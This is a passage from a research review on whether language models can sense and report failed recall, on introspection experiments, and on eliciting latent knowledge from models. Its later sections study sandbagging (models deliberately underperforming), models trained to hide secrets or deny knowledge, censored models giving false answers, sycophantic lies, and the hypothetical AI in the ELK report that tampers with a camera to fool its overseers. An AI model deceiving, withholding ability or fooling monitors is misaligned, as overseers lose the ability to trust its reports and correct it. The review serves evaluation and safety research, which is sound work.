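None of these results establishes a feeling of knowing in Hart's sense, because a model can predict its own success perfectly without distinguishing answers it has stored but can't recall from answers it never learned. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, has stored the answers to another 20 but fails to recall them, and never learned the remaining 30. The table compares two scores it might give.

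| Questions | Number | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 50 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Stored but not recalled | 20 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Never stored | 30 | 0 | 0.1 |

Score A predicts correct answers with an AUROC of 1 and perfect calibration. But it is the same for every failed question, so its AUROC for separating stored from unstored answers among these is 0.5. Score B predicts correct answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.80, because it ranks the 20 unrecalled answers as highly as the correct ones. But it separates those 20 from the 30 the model never learned with an AUROC of 1. Only Score B would help someone looking for hidden knowledge, even though it looks overconfident by the usual standard.

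Training a model to predict its success pushes it towards Score A. If all 30 sampled answers to a question are wrong, the training data for P(IK) contain 30 copies of the question labelled "I don't know", whether or not the model has stored the answer. Fu and colleagues likewise train their model to output "no" for questions it gets wrong. If a model had something like a feeling of knowing, this training could weaken that feeling.

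A score that predicts success may still help distinguish between failures. If 3 of 30 samples are right, the ideal P(IK) is 10%, which is higher than for a question the model never answers correctly. P(IK) would therefore rank the first question above the second, even when the greedy answer to both is wrong. It helps least with the most interesting failures, because the ideal P(IK) is near zero for a word like "unilateralism", which Qwen2.5-72B missed in all 21 attempts.

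*Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) compares how well people and models predict people's recognition memory, not the models' own. In the experiment, 78 people read pairs of sentences in which the second was hard to parse, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." They rated how memorable the second sentence was from 1 to 10, and later tried to pick out the sentences they had read from a mixture of old and new ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o rated the same sentences 100 times each. People's ratings predicted which sentences they would recognise, but none of the models' ratings predicted people's recognition comparably well.

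This experiment tested how well three older models predict human memory. It never tested the models' own memory, so it doesn't support Liu and colleagues' description of this line of work as showing that GPT models largely fail to predict their own future memory. The people also had an advantage, because each could take into account how closely they had just read a sentence, while the models could judge only the sentence itself.

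Researchers could run Hart's test on a model with existing measures. They could take questions that the model repeatedly fails to answer and record J or P(IK) before showing it any options. They could then test recognition with P(True), by checking whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability of being true than several plausible wrong ones. The result would be the AUROC of J or P(IK) for predicting recognition, calculated only on the failed questions. It may well be lower than the AUROC for all questions, as it was for people in Koriat's 1995 experiment.

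The 1,149 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong 16 times would be a good place to start. The answer options should include the model's most common wrong answer, because J rises when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. With easier options, a model might pick the right answer by elimination, and a score that mostly reflects the strength of a wrong answer could be mistaken for a feeling of knowing.

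## Whether models can report a failed retrieval

People who cannot recall a word can say whether they feel they know it, and they are right more often than chance. Xia and colleagues tested whether language models can do the same. For each definition, a model could reply with the word, "TOT" if it felt it knew the word but could not retrieve it, or "DK" if it did not know the word. Fourteen models answered in a new conversation. Four of them also answered in the conversation where they had failed, after the researchers rejected their wrong answer.

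In neither setting did Qwen2.5-72B reply "TOT" for "unilateralism". It answered "isolationism" again in the new conversation and "DK" inside the episode.

### How much a "TOT" reply reveals

Counting how often "TOT" is correct would be misleading. Models recognised about 92% of the English words they had failed to produce, leaving aside unclear cases, so a model that always replied "TOT" would be right 92% of the time. Xia and colleagues therefore used an odds ratio:

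odds ratio = (odds of "TOT" for recognised words) / (odds of "TOT" for unrecognised words)

The odds are the number of "TOT" replies divided by the number of other replies. If a model replies "TOT" to 75 of 100 recognised words and 5 of 10 unrecognised words, the odds are 3 and 1, so the odds ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means "TOT" is equally likely for both kinds of failure.

The odds ratio was 1.06 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.50) within the failed episode, across 3,399 failures in English and Chinese, and 0.90 (0.74 to 1.09) in new conversations. The second estimate excludes models that replied "TOT" to fewer than 5% or more than 90% of their failures in a language, because their replies hardly varied.

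Neither result shows that the models could tell the two kinds of failure apart, but a small effect is possible. With an odds ratio of 1.50, a model that replied "TOT" to 60% of the words it did not recognise would reply "TOT" to 69% of the words it recognised.

Recognition is also an imperfect measure of whether a model has stored a word. Given the first letter, the models produced 63% of the English words they had recognised and 49% of those they had not. A model that replied "TOT" to exactly the words it could produce with this cue would have an odds ratio of about 1.75, and the Chinese figures give nearly the same ratio. The upper limit of 1.50 suggests that the models' reports were less accurate than that, but it does not rule out reports that were right somewhat more often than chance. Comparing the replies directly with the results of the cue test would be more sensitive.

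### A habit of the model family

How often a model replied "TOT" had little to do with how many words it recognised but could not produce. Across the 1,503 English definitions, Gemma 3 27B gave this reply 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. The number of words a model recognised but could not produce varied much less, from 132 to 521. Under the strict definition, Mistral failed to produce 39% of the words, so it must often have replied "TOT" for words it could produce.

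The replies also depended on how the researchers asked. In English, Llama 3.1 70B replied "TOT" to only 10 definitions in new conversations, but to 78% of its recognised failures inside the episode. In Chinese, three of the four models replied "TOT" to 84–99% of their recognised failures inside the episode, while Llama 3.1 8B never did.

Xia and colleagues attribute the differences in new conversations to model family and suspect that later stages of training shape them. They found that Qwen2.5-14B and a reasoning model built from the same base reported failures differently. When a model doesn't report a failure, training may therefore have discouraged the report, or the model may have had nothing to report. Testing base models would help separate these explanations.

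### Spoken ratings and computed signals

A model's internal states and token probabilities might still distinguish failures that its replies do not. Before each naming attempt, Xia and colleagues asked four models to rate from 0 to 100 their confidence that they could pick the word from four options. They also asked a yes-or-no version of the question and recorded the probability of "yes". They compared these judgments with a probe on the hidden states, the entropy of 20 sampled answers, and P(True). The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two languages.

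| Signal | Failed or successful naming | Recognised or unrecognised failure |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.72–0.84 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.58–0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.52–0.70 | Above chance in 3 of 8 tests |
| Spoken rating | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.56 |

All the computed signals predicted naming failures better than chance, but the spoken rating was close to chance even when the researchers told models to use the full scale and avoid round numbers. Each model still used only 3 to 19 different ratings, compared with at least 440 different values of P(True). The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two best signals require the model to answer first. But the probe and the probability of "yes", which are available before any answer, also did better than the spoken rating.

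No signal reliably separated failures where the model recognised the word from those where it did not, although the probability of "yes" did so in some English tests. This comparison is close to Hart's test for the spoken rating and the yes-or-no question, because both measures concern whether the model would recognise the word. The main difference is that Hart's participants gave their judgment after trying to recall the answer.

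The tests may also have been too small to find an effect like the one in people. Koriat's students reached an AUROC of roughly 0.60 on questions they left blank. Each model had only 18 to 41 unrecognised failures in English, and the probe's 95% interval for Qwen2.5-72B ran from 0.38 to 0.65, which includes the students' score. The Chinese tests had 75 to 137 such failures per model, and the upper limits of the probe's intervals were between 0.56 and 0.61.

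### The item-difficulty objection

A signal may predict failures well without depending much on what the model itself remembers. Most models will fail to produce a rare word, so a probe could predict failure by detecting that the definition describes something obscure. A person who has never seen the model's answers could make the same prediction.

Xia and colleagues tested this with two predictors that had no access to the model. The first used a word's frequency, length, token count, and the set of words it came from. It scored 0.60–0.61 in English and 0.73–0.75 in Chinese, where it beat every probe. The second averaged how often the other five models had failed on the same word. It scored 0.86–0.93, higher than P(True) and any probe in either language.

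The probe may still contain information about the particular model. The second predictor had the results of more than a hundred attempts at each word, while the probe had only a single hidden state. To find out whether the probe adds anything, researchers need to look at questions that one model can answer and another cannot.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. Across all the questions, the other model's states usually worked about as well. But two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so the other model's states could predict success on most questions by reflecting only whether that other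 model would answer correctly.

On the questions where the two models differed, a model's own states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was about 5%, and it did not appear for maths problems. It makes sense that stored facts would differ more between models than the features that make a maths problem hard.

Restricting the comparison to disagreements may exaggerate the advantage. If the other model's hidden states show that it will succeed, that information is misleading here, because the model under test has failed. The result still suggests that hidden states carry some information specific to the model's own recall, since otherwise the two probes should have done about equally well. But even the models' own states predicted success much less accurately on these questions than on the full sets.

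### Using confidence without stating it

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) gave models a reason to use their confidence instead of asking them to report it. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose earlier performance it has seen. The goal is to maximise the team's score, so the model should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

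Obvious signs of difficulty could also guide these choices, so Ackerman controlled for a question's topic, length, answer type and similar features. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the partial correlation between a model's choice and its earlier success was at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. For models that provided token probabilities, the correlation between choice and earlier uncertainty reached nearly 0.5.

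The signs of difficulty often predicted the models' choices at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did. Some of these signs misled the models, and several passed on questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

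A second game tested whether a model could anticipate its own answer. The model saw a question it had answered before, was told that its answer had been wrong, and had to choose a different one without seeing the first. Ackerman compared this with a version in which the first answer had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise could not explain this increase on either set of questions.

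Ackerman draws an analogy with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can feel that they know a word without being able to say it. Models did well at different things in the two games, which suggests that judging whether one can answer is separate from anticipating the answer. But the second game used questions the model had already answered, so it did not test the model's access to an answer it could not produce. The newest models in the study date from August 2025.

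### How a model computes spoken confidence

Confidence scores can track accuracy when a model rates answers it has already given, even though the ratings for missing words were near chance. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate its confidence. The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

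Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model computes its confidence only when it has to state it, by changing the hidden states at different points in the text. Adding a direction associated with high confidence just after the answer raised the confidence rating, and adding the opposite direction lowered it. These changes had the most effect at layers 21–25. The same changes made just before the model stated its confidence had the most effect at later layers, 30–35. The researchers conclude that the model assesses the answer as it finishes processing it, stores the result, and retrieves it for the rating.

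They also copied the hidden state just after a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence answer. The confidence rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping states between two high-confidence answers had much less effect, so the state must carry information about confidence, not just about the answer. That information also explained differences in the ratings that token probabilities did not.

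This helps explain why P(True) works better than a rating given in advance. A model can assess an answer by checking how well it fits the question, but it cannot do this before it has produced an answer. A model could use the mechanism to detect that "isolationism" is probably wrong, but not to determine whether it had stored "unilateralism".

### The dispute over introspection

Some researchers would call this introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. The definition makes no claim about consciousness.

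*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard with two conditions. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that no one could work out from the input alone. The second requires the model to represent something about its own states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold would meet the first condition but not the second.

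Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had divided sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states. After seeing labelled examples, the model could predict which group a new sentence belonged to. A simple classifier with access only to the input predicted the groups at least as well. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by a direction in the hidden states unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group. The model could therefore have done the original task from the sentences alone.

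*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the hidden states directly. On some trials, researchers added a vector for a concept to the hidden states of Claude models, then asked whether the models detected an injected thought. The models sometimes did, with few false alarms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that open models could also detect an injection but often named the wrong concept, commonly "apple".

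Singh and colleagues argue that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not manipulate its hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when given the option to report a manipulated prompt, the models could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but say they are not claiming that models lack it.

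### Locating an internal change

The strongest recent evidence comes from a test that models could not pass just by sensing that something was unusual. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues gave three models a text with ten marked positions. They either added a concept vector at one position or changed nothing, then asked the model to name the position or answer "none". The text was the same in both cases.

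The models chose the correct position 44–66% of the time when results were averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. Random guessing would give 10%. Replacing the marked words with words for the concepts did not produce the same result, and adding random vectors of equal size left accuracy below chance. The researchers traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. One group affected whether the model reported a change, and the other affected which position it named. When the researchers redirected the second group's attention to a different position, the model most often named that position.

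These results meet the condition for privileged access, because the input contained no clue to the right answer. But a mechanism that detects the most unusual position could give the same answers, so the results do not establish whether the models represent their own states. Zou and colleagues count such detection as a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way, so the dispute is partly about how to define introspection.

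The accuracy figures also come from favourable conditions, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. False alarms were common with some labels. When the positions were labelled with digits in random order, Llama 3.1 8B reported a change in 87% of the runs that had none.

For someone trying to find out what a model knows, the reliability of its reports matters more than the mechanism behind them. A model could usefully report failed retrievals through a simple internal threshold. But an injected vector is a strong, artificial change, while a word the model has stored but fails to retrieve may leave only a weak trace. Detecting injected vectors is therefore limited evidence that a model could detect failed retrievals.

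Models can also leave strong internal states unreported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) induced a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and could be decoded at the point where the model formed its answer. Without special training, the model's reports of the state barely exceeded those in matched controls. After training, it could name the state without error.

### Training models to report what they know

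Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer trivia questions. They asked for the answer in one conversation and whether the model knew it in another, so the model could not base the second reply on the first. They then compared the two using a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

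The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions to which the model replied "yes, I know". The false alarm rate is the same share for wrongly answered questions. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a distance on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that said yes to 84% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong would have a d′ of about 1.

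Gemini 3 Flash's replies matched its actual success on 90.7% of questions, a higher rate than GPT-5.2's or Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But it answered 92.7% of questions correctly, so saying yes every time would have matched more often. Its d′, which corrects for a model's general tendency to say yes, was 0.68, the lowest of the three.

To train each model, Park and colleagues repeatedly made many slightly altered copies of it, scored each copy on both questions, and moved the model's weights towards the changes that scored best. A "yes" earned two points if the answer was correct and none if it was wrong, while a "no" earned one point either way.

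| Model | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which let the model reply "I don't know" instead of answering. For Qwen2.5-3B, correct answers and "I don't know" replies to questions it would have gotten wrong rose from about 60% to 78% of the total.

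The models might have learned only which trivia questions are hard or which subjects are familiar. To control for this, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about invented events, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to judge its own knowledge. On the invented facts, its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The events' fame could not explain this increase, because nobody had written about them before the dataset came out.

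Familiarity with the questions could still explain some of this result. The researchers had taught the model half of the invented question-answer pairs, and it answered about half of the questions correctly. If the test included both halves, as this suggests, the model could have said yes to questions it had seen before. A version of Reder and Ritter's design could test this by showing the model all the questions but only half of the answers.

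### Training reports of failed retrieval

This training has the same limit as training for P(IK). It improves a model's warnings about wrong answers, but it rewards "no" for every failure, whether or not the model has stored the answer.

Researchers could instead train a model on labels that separate the two cases. They could collect questions that the model repeatedly fails to answer and test whether it has stored each answer, for example by having it complete the original passage. They could then reward "TOT" for stored answers and "DK" for the rest, and test the model on facts that this training did not include.

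Results on other internal information suggest that such training could work. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuned models detected injected concepts with up to 95.5% accuracy, gave no false alarms, and correctly named 71.2% of concepts that were not in their training.

Some reports can become accurate without direct training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences over features such as the price and noise of a washing machine. They never trained it to describe those preferences. Early on, its choices already matched the preferences well, but its descriptions correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After further training, the correlation rose to 0.83. Smaller models learned to make the choices but not to describe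 the preferences accurately.

Accurate reports can still depend on the wrong information. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may learn to use something that merely correlates with the internal state it is supposed to report. For failed retrieval, it could learn to reply "TOT" to questions about famous people and "DK" to questions about obscure ones. To prevent this, they change the internal signal during training so that only a report based on that signal is correct. They found that this made reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data.

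A second model can provide another check. *Looking Inward* (2024) argues that a model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same record of it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), untrained self-reports failed a related test. A model's behaviour had a correlation of 0.24 with its own answers and 0.35 with the average of other models' answers about themselves. For failed retrieval, both models would learn from the same "TOT" and "DK" labels. If the second did as well as the first, the reports would probably reflect the questions and not the first model's memory.

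The main uncertainty is whether a failed retrieval leaves anything for a model to report. A model cannot search its parameters for a fact and has only the hidden states that the question produces. If these are the same whether or not it has stored the answer, training it to report stored answers will not help. Ruscio and Thompson could read the right first token from the hidden states in some failures, so the hidden states may contain something to report, though being able to read an answer from them does not prove that the model had stored it. A first step that takes little compute would be to train a probe on the same labels. If the probe separated stored from unstored answers on new questions, and did so better than a probe on another model's hidden states, there would be good reason to try training the model to make these reports.

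## Using these signals to look for latent knowledge

Evaluators usually test whether a model knows something by asking it and marking the answer. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had stored more than 70% of the Wikipedia facts that it failed to recall, and stronger models had stored a larger share. A model may also be able to recall the answer but not give it. Signs of partial access could help evaluators find both kinds of knowledge, but most tests for these signs require someone to know the right answer already.

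### The latent-knowledge problem

The problem is hardest when nobody can check the model's answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict this footage correctly, the system must have worked out that the camera will show something false, but people can't tell this from the footage.

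The developers could train a "reporter", an added part of the system that uses its internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would fit those answers equally well. A direct translator reports what the system has worked out about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage. The two disagree only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training will favour the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

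Recall failures are easier to study because someone can usually look up the answer. But if evaluators develop a test on questions with known answers and then use it on questions with unknown answers, they run the same risk as the vault's developers. The test may have been measuring something that only correlated with the truth.

### A testing sequence

The methods in the earlier sections form a natural sequence, from the cheapest test to those that need the most access or information.

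| Step | What it can find | Access needed | Is the right answer needed to run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Answers the model gives readily | Text | No |
| Sample again | Answers it gives only some of the time | Text, with random sampling | No |
| Allow thinking | Answers that need extra computation | Text | No |
| Test recognition | Answers it can pick out but not produce | Text | Yes, to write the options |
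| Give a cue | Answers it can complete from a fragment | Text for a hint, control of the reply for a first token | Yes, to choose the cue |
| Read internal signals | Traces of answers it never writes | Token probabilities or hidden states | Depends on the method |

An evaluator can run some tests without knowing the right answer, but still needs that answer to mark the results. Repeated sampling, for example, shows which answers the model gives and how often, but the most frequent one may be a consistent mistake.

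A few samples will often miss an accessible answer. Xia and colleagues calculate that a word the model gives 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in 10 samples.

Thinking helps models recover many facts that they cannot recall directly, but it may also let them infer answers they never stored. The difference matters to a researcher studying memory, but less to an evaluator checking whether a model can supply dangerous information, which is equally dangerous whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

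In a recognition test, the evaluator has to include the right answer among the options. An evaluator who does not know the right answer can instead ask the model to rate its own sampled answers, but this only helps if one of the samples is right.

Cueing a model with the first token of the right answer has the same limitation, since someone must already know the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* therefore presents its cue as a way to measure which errors are recoverable, not to correct them in use. The researchers also tried every possible first letter, which doesn't require knowing the answer but barely raised accuracy.

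Reading hidden states requires a model with public weights or the developer's cooperation. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well additional data can replace this access in lie detection. On average, a classifier trained on 100 exchanges with access to one hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.92, while one trained on 3,000 exchanges without hidden states reached 0.90. The layer nearest the output provided almost all of the benefit, so a developer could help an auditor detect lies without giving access to the whole model. Finding an unspoken answer may require access to other layers, since Ruscio and Thompson found such answers in the middle of the network.

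The tests are fairly cheap. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of running their full set of questions on a frontier model at about $500, for 2,150 facts with ten questions each. A bigger problem than cost is that an evaluator who runs many tests will eventually get a positive result by chance. Suppose each of five independent tests has a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that the model has stored an answer. About 41% of the answers the model has not stored will then pass at least one test (1 − 0.9^5). The evaluator should therefore run the whole sequence on facts that the model cannot have learned, and compare the results.

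### How much a signal says depends on the base rate

Suppose a signal appears for 70% of the failed questions whose answers the model has stored, and for 40% of those whose answers it has not. What the signal tells an evaluator depends on the base rate, the share of all failures in which the model has stored the answer:

P(stored | signal) = (0.7 × base rate) / (0.7 × base rate + 0.4 × (1 − base rate))

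If the base rate is 60%, then among 100 failures the signal appears for 42 of the 60 stored answers and 16 of the 40 unstored ones, so 72% of the answers it flags are stored. If the base rate is 10%, it appears for 7 of the 10 stored answers and 36 of the 90 unstored ones, so only 16% of the answers it flags are stored.

| Base rate | Chance of being stored if the signal appears | Chance if it does not |
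|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 43% |
| 10% | 16% | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but both base rates are realistic. Calderon and colleagues' results imply that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had stored 58% of the facts it failed to recall even with thinking, and the 1-billion-parameter model 13%. The invented signal is also fairly good. Its AUROC of 0.65 is close to the highest that Xia and colleagues found for any signal that might separate recognised from unrecognised failures.

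A second signal of the same strength would raise the figure from 16% to 25% if it were independent of the first. But two signals often respond to the same thing, such as a familiar name, and then the second adds much less.

An evaluator can estimate the base rate by taking a sample of questions with known answers and testing whether the model has stored those answers, for instance by having it complete the original passages. The rate may be different for the questions that matter most. It should be low for a subject that the developer filtered out of the training data and high for a subject that the developer trained the model not to discuss.

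### Telling inability from withholding

So far, the sequence assumes the model is trying to answer. A model that withholds an answer could also choose the wrong option in a recognition test, ignore a cue, or say that it doesn't know. If it gives the right answer at any step, and guessing cannot explain it, the evaluator knows the answer was available. But the evaluator learns much less from failure at every step if the model may be withholding the answer.

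Changing something that should affect a model's willingness to answer, but not its memory, helps distinguish withholding from failed recall. Goyal and colleagues drew their examples from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies by language models. In some of them, the user states a harmful intent and the model denies knowing the answer to a question about a hazardous subject, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. Such a denial is unlikely to be a recall failure.

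Psychologists who test for faked memory problems use a different method. A person who knows nothing will score at chance on a multiple-choice test, so a person who scores well below chance must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on three small models, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so chance was 10%. No model scored below chance in any subject when told to underperform deliberately, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

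Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, mostly ignored the instruction to do badly. Llama 3 8B followed it, but by favouring options in the middle of the list regardless of their content. As a result, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was option E. Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when told to pick the least likely option, and their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0%. A score well below chance is therefore a strong sign of withholding, but a model may also be withholding when it scores at or above chance. In small models, a sudden preference for certain positions, like Llama's, may be a more useful warning sign.

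Further training can also reveal withheld ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team modified five models so that some of them underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to find out which. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden ability, while prompting did not do so reliably. Improvement after training does not by itself prove that a model was withholding ability, since reinforcement learning also improves honest recall. But one demonstration can hardly teach a model many separate facts, so a large gain from it suggests that the model already had the ability.

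### Models trained to keep a secret

To compare methods of finding withheld knowledge, researchers need models that withhold something the researchers already know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made 20 such models based on Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without saying it. They trained each model to give hints about one common noun and never to confirm a correct guess. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

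The researchers tried each method ten times on every model. The internal methods used either the logit lens or sparse autoencoder features and took the strongest candidates from one of the later layers as guesses.

| Method | Found the word at least once in ten attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
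| Starting the model's reply for it, after several hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

These models would not say the word when asked, but their hidden states often contained it. They differ from a model with a recall failure because they have to draw on the word all the time to give good hints. The task is also easy in one respect, since another model could usually guess the word from the hints alone, while a model with a real secret might not give any hints.

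In a follow-up study with more varied secrets, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained new Taboo models and two other kinds of model. One kind followed a coded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in a particular language, without revealing the instruction. The other gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, tried to guess each secret with or without help from each method.

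When the auditor asked about the secrets directly, methods that had the model continue text already started for it succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. The gender result is less impressive because guessing would be right half the time. Internal methods also improved the auditor's guesses about these two secrets, but by less. No method worked well on the new Taboo models.

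Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the hidden states may contain no trace of it. The internal methods worked better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use what it knew. An evaluator looking for withheld knowledge should therefore read the hidden states while the model does a task that depends on the knowledge, not only while it denies having it.

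The way researchers create a secret can also make it too easy to find. In an earlier draft of the follow-up study, the training data for the Taboo and gender models contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' hidden states towards their secrets and made the internal methods look unrealistically good on Taboo. The original Taboo models had similarly narrow training data, so the table's results for internal methods may be too high as well.

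### Models that censor what they know

Some models withhold information without researchers having set this up. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often refuse to answer or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions, chose 90 that often drew false answers, and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. They asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times.

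Across its ten answers, the smaller model mentioned 26% of the facts before training on general examples of honesty and 73% after. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the training could not have taught the model the missing facts. Training on ordinary chat data also helped somewhat, which suggests that some of the gain came from disrupting the censorship rather than from encouraging honesty. No method removed all the false answers.

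The models could also judge their own answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models could tell true from false nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects. This is useful because an evaluator can run such a recognition test without knowing the answer. But the researchers left out ambiguous answers and favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. Results could be worse on questions that a model always refuses.

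Methods that worked on the artificial secrets did not always work elsewhere. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation had worked well for the coded instructions and the user's gender, but it made the Qwen models' answers less honest.

### From honest failures to concealment

An evaluator might develop a signal on honest recall failures, where the truth is easy to check, and then use it on a model that may be concealing something. None of these studies tested exactly this, but several tested whether a signal learned in one setting works in another.

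In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In an addition task, a sum counted as true for Bob if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes only on prompts containing "Alice" and applied them to prompts containing "Bob". The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

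In a harder version, which is closer to the evaluator's problem, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap between following Bob's errors (0.53) and following the truth (0.87).

These results suggest that a probe can find knowledge that a model's answers contradict. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to say. The truth and the model's answer are the same for Alice's questions, so the training data does not favour either. This resembles the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses the same ambiguity and points to cases where one probe fails but a different probe could still recover the information. A failed probe, like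 a failed answer, is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

Later studies of larger models found that how well probes transfer depends on the kind of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Transfer between these five kinds and sycophantic lies was better in base models than in chat models, so later training seems to have changed how the models represent sycophantic lies. Goyal and colleagues' classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. More training data often slightly lowered the score on new kinds, probably because the classifiers learned details specific to the first kind.

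In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a knowledge signal carries over to concealment. They asked models general questions that the models could answer and questions that nobody could answer, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. After each question they inserted the same reply, which denied knowing the answer. They then computed a "knowledge direction" from the average difference in hidden states between the two cases, without using any lies that the models had written.

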